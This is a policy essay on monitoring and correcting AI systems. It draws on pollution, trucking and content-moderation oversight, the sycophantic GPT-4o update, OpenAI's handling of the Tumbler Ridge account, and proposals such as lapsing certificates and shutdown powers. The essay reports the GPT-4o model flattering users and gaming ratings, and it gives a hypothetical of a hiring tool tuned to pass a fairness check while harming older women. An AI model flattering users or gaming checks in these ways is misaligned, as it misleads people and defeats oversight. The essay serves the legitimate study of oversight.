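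Emissions from the plants in the market were 20% to 30% lower than from the other 156 plants. The market plants held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of plants had complied with the old limits at the start. The regulator had ordered monitors for both groups, so the difference came from what it did with the readings. The trial can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the permit price or the overall cap, which the regulator tightened during the trial.

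An employer that sends the hiring tool's daily shortlisting ratio to a dashboard is in a similar position to the plants in the first Surat trial. The certificate the Fraunhofer researchers proposed, which a provider could lose over a bad reading, is closer to the second. A penalty gives companies a stronger reason to falsify their readings, so the data need better protection once money depends on them. Even before the market existed, the Gujarat regulator had found that devices calibrated by the plants gave consistently low readings. Independent technicians recalibrated the devices and found much higher emissions.

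### Who chooses and pays the checker

An earlier experiment in Gujarat changed auditors' incentives but not their schedule. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to commission yearly audits. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200, which is less than it cost to take the measurements properly.

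Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
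4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The changes cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Pollution from those plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants, which stood to lose the most from an honest report, cut their pollution the most.

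The trial tested the four changes as one package, so it can't show which mattered most. The third, having a second team repeat the measurement, is probably the hardest to copy for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney a fortnight later and expect a similar result, but a second AI auditor needs the same version of the model, the same data and an agreed test. Repeat checks would be feasible for hiring tools if vendors had to keep their rankings. A regulator could pick one employer in five and have another auditor recalculate the shortlisting ratio from the stored records. New York City's hiring law instead leaves employers to commission their own audits, much as Gujarat's plants did.

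A monitor may not stay independent for long, even when it is assigned centrally. In 2016 China's central government took automated air-quality stations out of local hands and gave them to six private companies, which it selected and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that the chance of a city giving other work to the company running its stations then rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%.

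After a city signed one of these contracts, the pollution reported by its stations fell while satellite readings stayed the same. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station. By a rough calculation, the contracts cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in those cities. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted, which supports the view that these leaders wanted better figures. Because the contracts were not assigned at random, this is strong circumstantial evidence of collusion, not proof.

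The stations in that study were already automatic and sent readings in real time, but the figures still became less reliable. Checks on AI systems could become less reliable in the same way, since many of the companies that verify these systems could also sell advice or software to the developers they check. The ban in California's SB 813 on payments that depend on results would not obviously cover such contracts. A stronger rule would bar verifiers from doing any other business with a developer while they check it and for some time afterwards.

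Missing readings can also be a sign that an organisation is avoiding bad results. In *What's Missing in Environmental Self-Monitoring?*, Mu, Rubin and Zou propose a way to test whether US local governments skip measurements when they expect bad air. They check whether monitors were off more often on days when the same governments had issued pollution warnings, since innocent breakdowns should be no more common on those days. A regulator could similarly check whether gaps in an AI company's logs tend to coincide with new releases or a surge in complaints.

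### Better compliance, but no fewer crashes

The US limits truck drivers' working hours to reduce crashes caused by fatigue. For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, but since 18 December 2017 nearly all have had to use electronic devices that are much harder to falsify. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

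Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, using millions of roadside inspections and official crash records. Many large trucking companies had installed the devices years before the law required it, while most small ones had waited. The researchers could therefore compare changes at small companies with changes at eight large ones that the new rule barely affected.

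Requiring electronic logging devices in trucks reduced violations of the limits on driving hours, as intended. At companies with a single truck, these violations fell by 43%. Across the industry, the most serious hours violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule began and by more than 50% once inspectors enforced it strictly, according to MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. But violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% at the single-truck companies. Crashes at small companies did not fall compared with those at large ones, and may have risen.

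The likely reason is that many drivers earn more when they cover more miles, so some drove faster once they could no longer work extra hours. Unsafe driving is also much more strongly linked to fatal crashes than fatigue is. The data end less than nine months after the rule began, so drivers and companies may have adapted since. Still, the policy would have looked like a clear success to anyone who checked only compliance with the hours rules.

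An AI company could shift its effort in the same way. After the July update, the hiring tool shortlisted 22% of women, whatever their age. Suppose half of the women who apply are over 45, and the vendor adjusts the tool until it shortlists 36% of the younger women and 18% of the older ones. The overall rate for women rises to 27%, so the tool again passes the daily check against the four-fifths rule, although it now shortlists fewer older women than before. The vendor may not have intended this, since engineers who tune a model to improve one number can easily make another worse without noticing.

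Checking more numbers would help, but each additional check brings its own false alarms. Overseers also need to measure the harm the rule exists to prevent, as the trucking researchers did by counting crashes. For many AI systems, information about harm arrives late or not at all, so overseers may have only the equivalent of the hours records.

### A record of every moderation decision

The closest existing system to continuous reporting by AI companies is probably the EU's public database of online platforms' moderation decisions, many of which are automated. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, hides it or otherwise restricts a user must give a statement of reasons. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that the platform must also send each decision "without undue delay" to the database, which the European Commission runs. Earlier transparency reports gave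 only totals for periods of six months or more.

When a moderator or a program decides, for example, to remove a video, the platform fills in a standard form with the grounds for the decision, the type of content, the restriction, the relevant dates and how far the process was automated. It then sends the form to the database, where anyone can read it. The record contains no personal information and doesn't identify the video, so outsiders can count decisions but can't look at the content to judge whether a decision was right.

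The DSA Transparency Database opened in September 2023. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million records from eight platforms in the second half of 2025. Both totals are equivalent to about 3.5 million records a day, over 600 times the daily number of medical device reports that the FDA receives.

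The first study found that a "remarkable fraction" of the data was inconsistent, and that X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. The researchers could compare the database with the periodic reports that the law also requires platforms to publish. The two should agree but often didn't, even on whether a person or a machine had made the decisions. Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). The companies may have used different definitions in the two places, but an outsider can't tell which version is right.

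Other problems look more like confusion than concealment. Snapchat recorded notices from "Trusted Flaggers", an official EU status for expert organisations, before anyone held that status, apparently because it confused them with its own programme of the same name. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) summarises earlier work that found platforms formally met the requirements but left out many of the optional details that would have made their records useful.

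The European Commission responded by introducing standard templates for the periodic reports from July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci checked the first reports in the new format and found that all eight platforms still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Adding every business and foreign tourist brings the total to only about 28.5 million. Google, which owns YouTube, blamed a lack of precise guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices. Facebook and Instagram sent nothing to the database for two days in July but soon caught up.

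Platforms often choose vague, catch-all categories when they explain their decisions, and the form may be part of the reason. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compares the database's categories with the platforms' own rules and finds that the two partly concern different subjects. The categories also overlap, so a platform often has several plausible choices. Stricter enforcement alone would not fix these problems with the form. However, some of this evidence comes from an automated classifier that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator, and the researchers can't say how much of the vagueness is due to the form and how much to platforms' unwillingness to be specific.

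A database of AI incidents or agents' actions could easily have the same faults. Regulators could copy one useful feature, collecting the same fact by two routes and investigating when the answers differ. Matching answers from the same company can both be wrong, so someone also needs to check a sample against the original evidence. Checking 1,000 random records against the original posts would probably reveal more about the quality of moderation than collecting another 100 million unchecked records. If 10% of the sampled records were wrong, the regulator could estimate the overall error rate to within about two percentage points.

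### What more frequent measurement costs

The cost of monitoring can rise more slowly than the number of readings. Zou cites 1993 estimates from the Environmental Protection Agency that a site measuring dust every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year, and one measuring daily about $41,000. Daily sites took six times as many readings for about twice the money, so the cost per reading fell from roughly $340 to $110. Moving all of the roughly 600 six-day sites to daily measurement would have added about $12 million a year to a national bill of $48 million.

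China expected its automated network to cost more than two billion yuan. Most of that went on instruments for pollutants the stations had not previously measured, but PM10 reporting became more honest because the cities' existing instruments were connected to the network. In Surat, plants had to pay between $2,800 and $4,200 for a basic chimney monitor, and each device also needed calibration and maintenance.

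Costs for AI will probably follow a similar pattern, except that staff time grows with the number of alerts that need investigating. The Surat regulator limited this work by focusing each week on the five plants with the worst emissions and the five with the most missing data.

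## What happens after an alert

An alert reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the nightly check on the hiring tool raises an alarm on 20 July because the women's shortlisting rate has fallen below four-fifths of the men's. The employer and the vendor then have six things to do, and different people usually control them:

| Step | Who usually decides | What delays the decision |
|---|---|---|
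| Confirm that the alert is real | The analyst on duty | Too little data, or a queue of other alerts |
| Rank it by severity | The analyst's manager or a safety team | Disagreement about what counts as serious |
| Find the cause | The vendor's engineers | Missing logs, or no access to the model |
| Correct the fault | A product manager or senior executive | Lost sales, or fear of breaking something else |
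| Tell the people affected | Lawyers and senior managers | Fear of lawsuits, or missing contact details |
| Check that the correction worked | Often the engineers who made it | Pressure to close the case |

Severity depends on how many people the fault affects, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the harm. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant while the job is open, but not easily after somebody else has started work, so an alert about wrongly rejected applicants gets more urgent every week.

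To find the cause, the vendor can run the same 1,000 stored CVs through the June and July versions. If the July version shortlists fewer women, the update is the cause. If both versions give the same result, the applicants or the jobs have probably changed. The vendor can make this comparison only if it has kept both versions.

All this takes time, and the tool may be rejecting people unfairly in the meantime. A temporary fix is worth making before anyone has confirmed the alert if

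p × h × t > c

where p is the chance that the alert is right, h is the daily harm if it is, t is the number of days needed to confirm it, and c is the cost of the temporary fix. Say 80 women apply each day and the fault wrongly rejects four of them. If the employer values each wrongful rejection at $1,000 and confirmation takes five days, an alert with a 20% chance of being right carries an expected harm of $4,000. Going back to the June version for $2,000 is then worthwhile. With a 5% chance, the expected harm is $1,000 and the employer should wait. The dollar figures are crude, but the calculation shows why weak evidence can justify a cheap, reversible step when it wouldn't justify a fine.

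After the correction, the vendor can rerun the stored CVs and get a first result within a day. Confirming it on live applications takes nearly six days, because the vendor needs about 450 applications from women to tell a shortlisting rate of 27% from one of 22% with reasonable confidence.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 was fast by these standards, but some of its staff had noticed something wrong before the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

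| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Before release | Ran automated tests and a trial with a small number of users, both with good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off |
| 24–25 April | Released the update to users |
| 26–27 April | Monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday the 27th it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage |
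| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published a detailed explanation |

The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained online about these kinds of reply.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them.

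None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The trial measured whether users liked the new model, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so flattery could improve its results. The expert testers were the only real check on the problem, but they had only an impression to set against the trial's numbers. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

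The correction was quick because OpenAI controlled the product and still had the old version. Publicity probably helped too. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the fault a big story and mentioned hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about it. Even so, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people could have used the faulty version in four or five days.

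OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a model's release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain known limitations of even small updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

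The later steps were weaker. OpenAI explained the fault publicly, but its account describes no attempt to contact users who had received dangerous advice. Restoring the previous version also brought back any faults it had. The mother in Utah had complained to the FTC before the update existed, so the rollback could not have fully addressed complaints like hers.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In the second case, OpenAI's monitoring worked as designed until someone had to decide whether to call the police. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who lived in Canada. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). Human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it. Some employees considered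 alerting the authorities, but the company did not do so.

On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack.

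In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained why the company had not told the police about the account (O'Leary, 2026). In June it had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, the method and the date. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account.

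British Columbia gives a harsher account in a lawsuit it filed in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history. Without that history, outsiders can't judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the reviewers knew in June. Most people who write about violence never commit any, so the attack alone does not prove that the reviewers were careless.

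The follow-up is easier to criticise. A ban stops one account from using ChatGPT, but it doesn't make the user less dangerous. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who opened new accounts, yet it didn't discover the attacker's second account until the police had released the attacker's name.

O'Leary's letter also suggests that OpenAI had begun changing its criteria some months earlier, so probably before the attack. When a company changes its threshold, it should apply the new one to its old cases, starting with the most serious. In March Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for roughly this when he called on OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

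OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds. Altman apologised to the town, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the broadcaster DW. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context and either dismiss them, act on the account or pass them on. A small number get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. Users can appeal against a ban.

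OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests, which countries they concerned or how many it had made in earlier quarters. The number therefore can't show whether the new threshold is better or just lower. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including the missing figures. To judge the threshold, an independent reviewer would need to know what the police found and to read a random sample of the cases OpenAI dismissed.

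Referrals can also do harm. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer held for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. The farmer's lawyer denies the accusation and says that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Police need both halves of a conversation to judge it. In response to the Tumbler Ridge case, Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for more openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police.

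### When staff stop responding

In both cases, people did read the warnings. Staff who receive too many may stop taking them seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue. The best measurements of it come from hospitals. Drew and colleagues (2014) counted the alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units with 77 beds in total. In 31 days the monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 89% were false.

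Prescription warnings have a similar problem. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, since a warning may not apply to a particular patient, but a habit of clicking past warnings makes it easier to miss an important one.

Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. If the first effect compounded, five extra reminders would reduce acceptance from 60% to about 10%. The researchers found no evidence that workload itself reduced acceptance. Removing repeated and uninformative alerts may therefore help more than hiring people to read them. These studies concern clinicians, though, and professional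 reviewers of chatbot conversations may behave differently.

Too few staff can cause long delays. If a monitor sends 500 alerts a day to five reviewers who can each handle 80, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After a month it contains 3,000 alerts, and a new one waits more than a week. Software can move the most serious alerts to the front, but serious alerts that it wrongly ranks as minor may wait indefinitely.

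Figures for AI companies are scarce. OpenAI's description of its review process doesn't include the number of alerts, the number of reviewers or the time a case takes. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that hiring staff who understand AI was one obstacle to monitoring. Investigations can also be expensive, as METR's review of the Hugging Face hack was.

### Approving some corrections in advance

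Regulation can delay a correction too. In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For the most common type of application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time the company takes to answer questions. If a chest X-ray tool starts missing tumours because hospitals have bought new scanners, patients may have to wait months for a retrained version.

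In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the maker uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the X-ray tool, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still detects at least 90% of tumours in a test set not used for training. If it detected only 88%, the maker couldn't release it under the plan. Extending the tool to a new disease would need a separate application.

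This encourages companies to decide what counts as an acceptable update before they have a commercial reason to release one. It wouldn't have caught the GPT-4o problem unless someone had thought to include sycophancy in the plan. Companies also run the tests themselves, so the FDA relies on honest results and on monitoring after the update.

### Certificates that lapse

For changes that nobody has approved in advance, Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding lapse automatically when a key assumption behind it stops being true, even if nobody has yet shown that the system is worse. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding and the conditions under which it remains valid.

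The hiring tool's January certificate might apply only to a named version of the model, a fixed set of instructions and office jobs. It would lapse when the vendor released the July update or an employer used the tool for warehouse jobs. Software could detect a new version by comparing its digital fingerprint with the approved one. A change in how applicants write their CVs would be harder to detect, so the certificate would also need a condition based on results, as in the Fraunhofer researchers' scheme.

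Letting a certificate lapse is fairer than imposing an automatic fine because a lapse means only that the old evidence no longer covers the current system, not that anyone broke a rule. But if every small change ended a certificate, vendors might put off urgent security repairs to avoid paying for another audit. A scheme could borrow from the FDA and let specified changes go ahead if they passed agreed tests. Other changes could make the certificate provisional for, say, 30 days while an auditor examined them. The scheme would also work only if customers cared whether a certificate was valid, which they might not unless a law, contract or insurer required one.

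### Power to stop a system

In its November 2026 recommendations, the California governor's office proposed giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Such an order could stop a dangerous model from running, which a lapsed certificate can't do. Companies would need verified shutdown procedures and continuing outside checks. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. The proposals followed an executive order that revived parts of a bill Governor Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

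A law would have to define an emergency and let companies challenge an order quickly. Stopping a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong, so officials would need narrower options, such as cutting an agent's internet access or restoring an older version. Officials couldn't shut down copies of a model whose weights the developer had already published.

The state can use a shutdown power only if it learns of the emergency in time. During the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's agents were running inside the company, where no regulator could see them. The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer. The bill would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous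 models. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors stationed at every operating nuclear plant and rotates them so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. A government evaluator at an AI company could similarly read alerts as they arrived and ask engineers why they had closed a case. The government would have to compete with AI companies to recruit people who could understand the answers.

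OpenAI is voluntarily bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November 2026). The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. This could give outsiders much better evidence, but the assessors would still lack a regulator's power to order a correction.

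### Raising the consequences in steps

Tying consequences to alerts could penalize companies for false alarms. If a regulator monitored 1,000 hiring tools and each monitor raised one false alarm a year, automatic fines would lead to about 1,000 mistaken penalties a year. Companies would also have a reason to make their monitors less sensitive. On the other hand, pollution didn't detectably fall in the first Surat trial, where continuous readings couldn't lead directly to a penalty.

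The consequences can instead become more serious as the evidence gets stronger. For the hiring tool, a regulator might use these steps:

| Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|
| One automated alert | The vendor preserves its logs and both versions, and responds within two days |
| The vendor or employer confirms the fault on stored CVs | The employer returns to the June version or has people review every application |
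| An independent auditor confirms that the tool harmed applicants | The employer tells them and reconsiders their applications, and the certificate lapses |
| An investigator finds that the vendor ignored or hid the fault | The regulator imposes a fine or bans the tool |

A false alarm would then take up some of the vendor's staff time. OpenAI's engineers followed a similar order with GPT-4o. They changed its instructions on Sunday night and began the full withdrawal on Monday. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI could have added a step between banning the account and calling the police, such as a second review by outside experts and a search for other accounts.

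Steps also let a vendor stall, since one that never confirms a fault never reaches the second row. The regulator could prevent this by moving to the next step automatically when the vendor misses a deadline. The vendor would then be penalised for failing to respond, not for the alarm. If the possible harm is severe and irreversible, the regulator should be able to pause a system before anyone has confirmed the fault. To protect companies from a mistaken order, the pause could end after ten days unless an independent reviewer found enough evidence to extend it.
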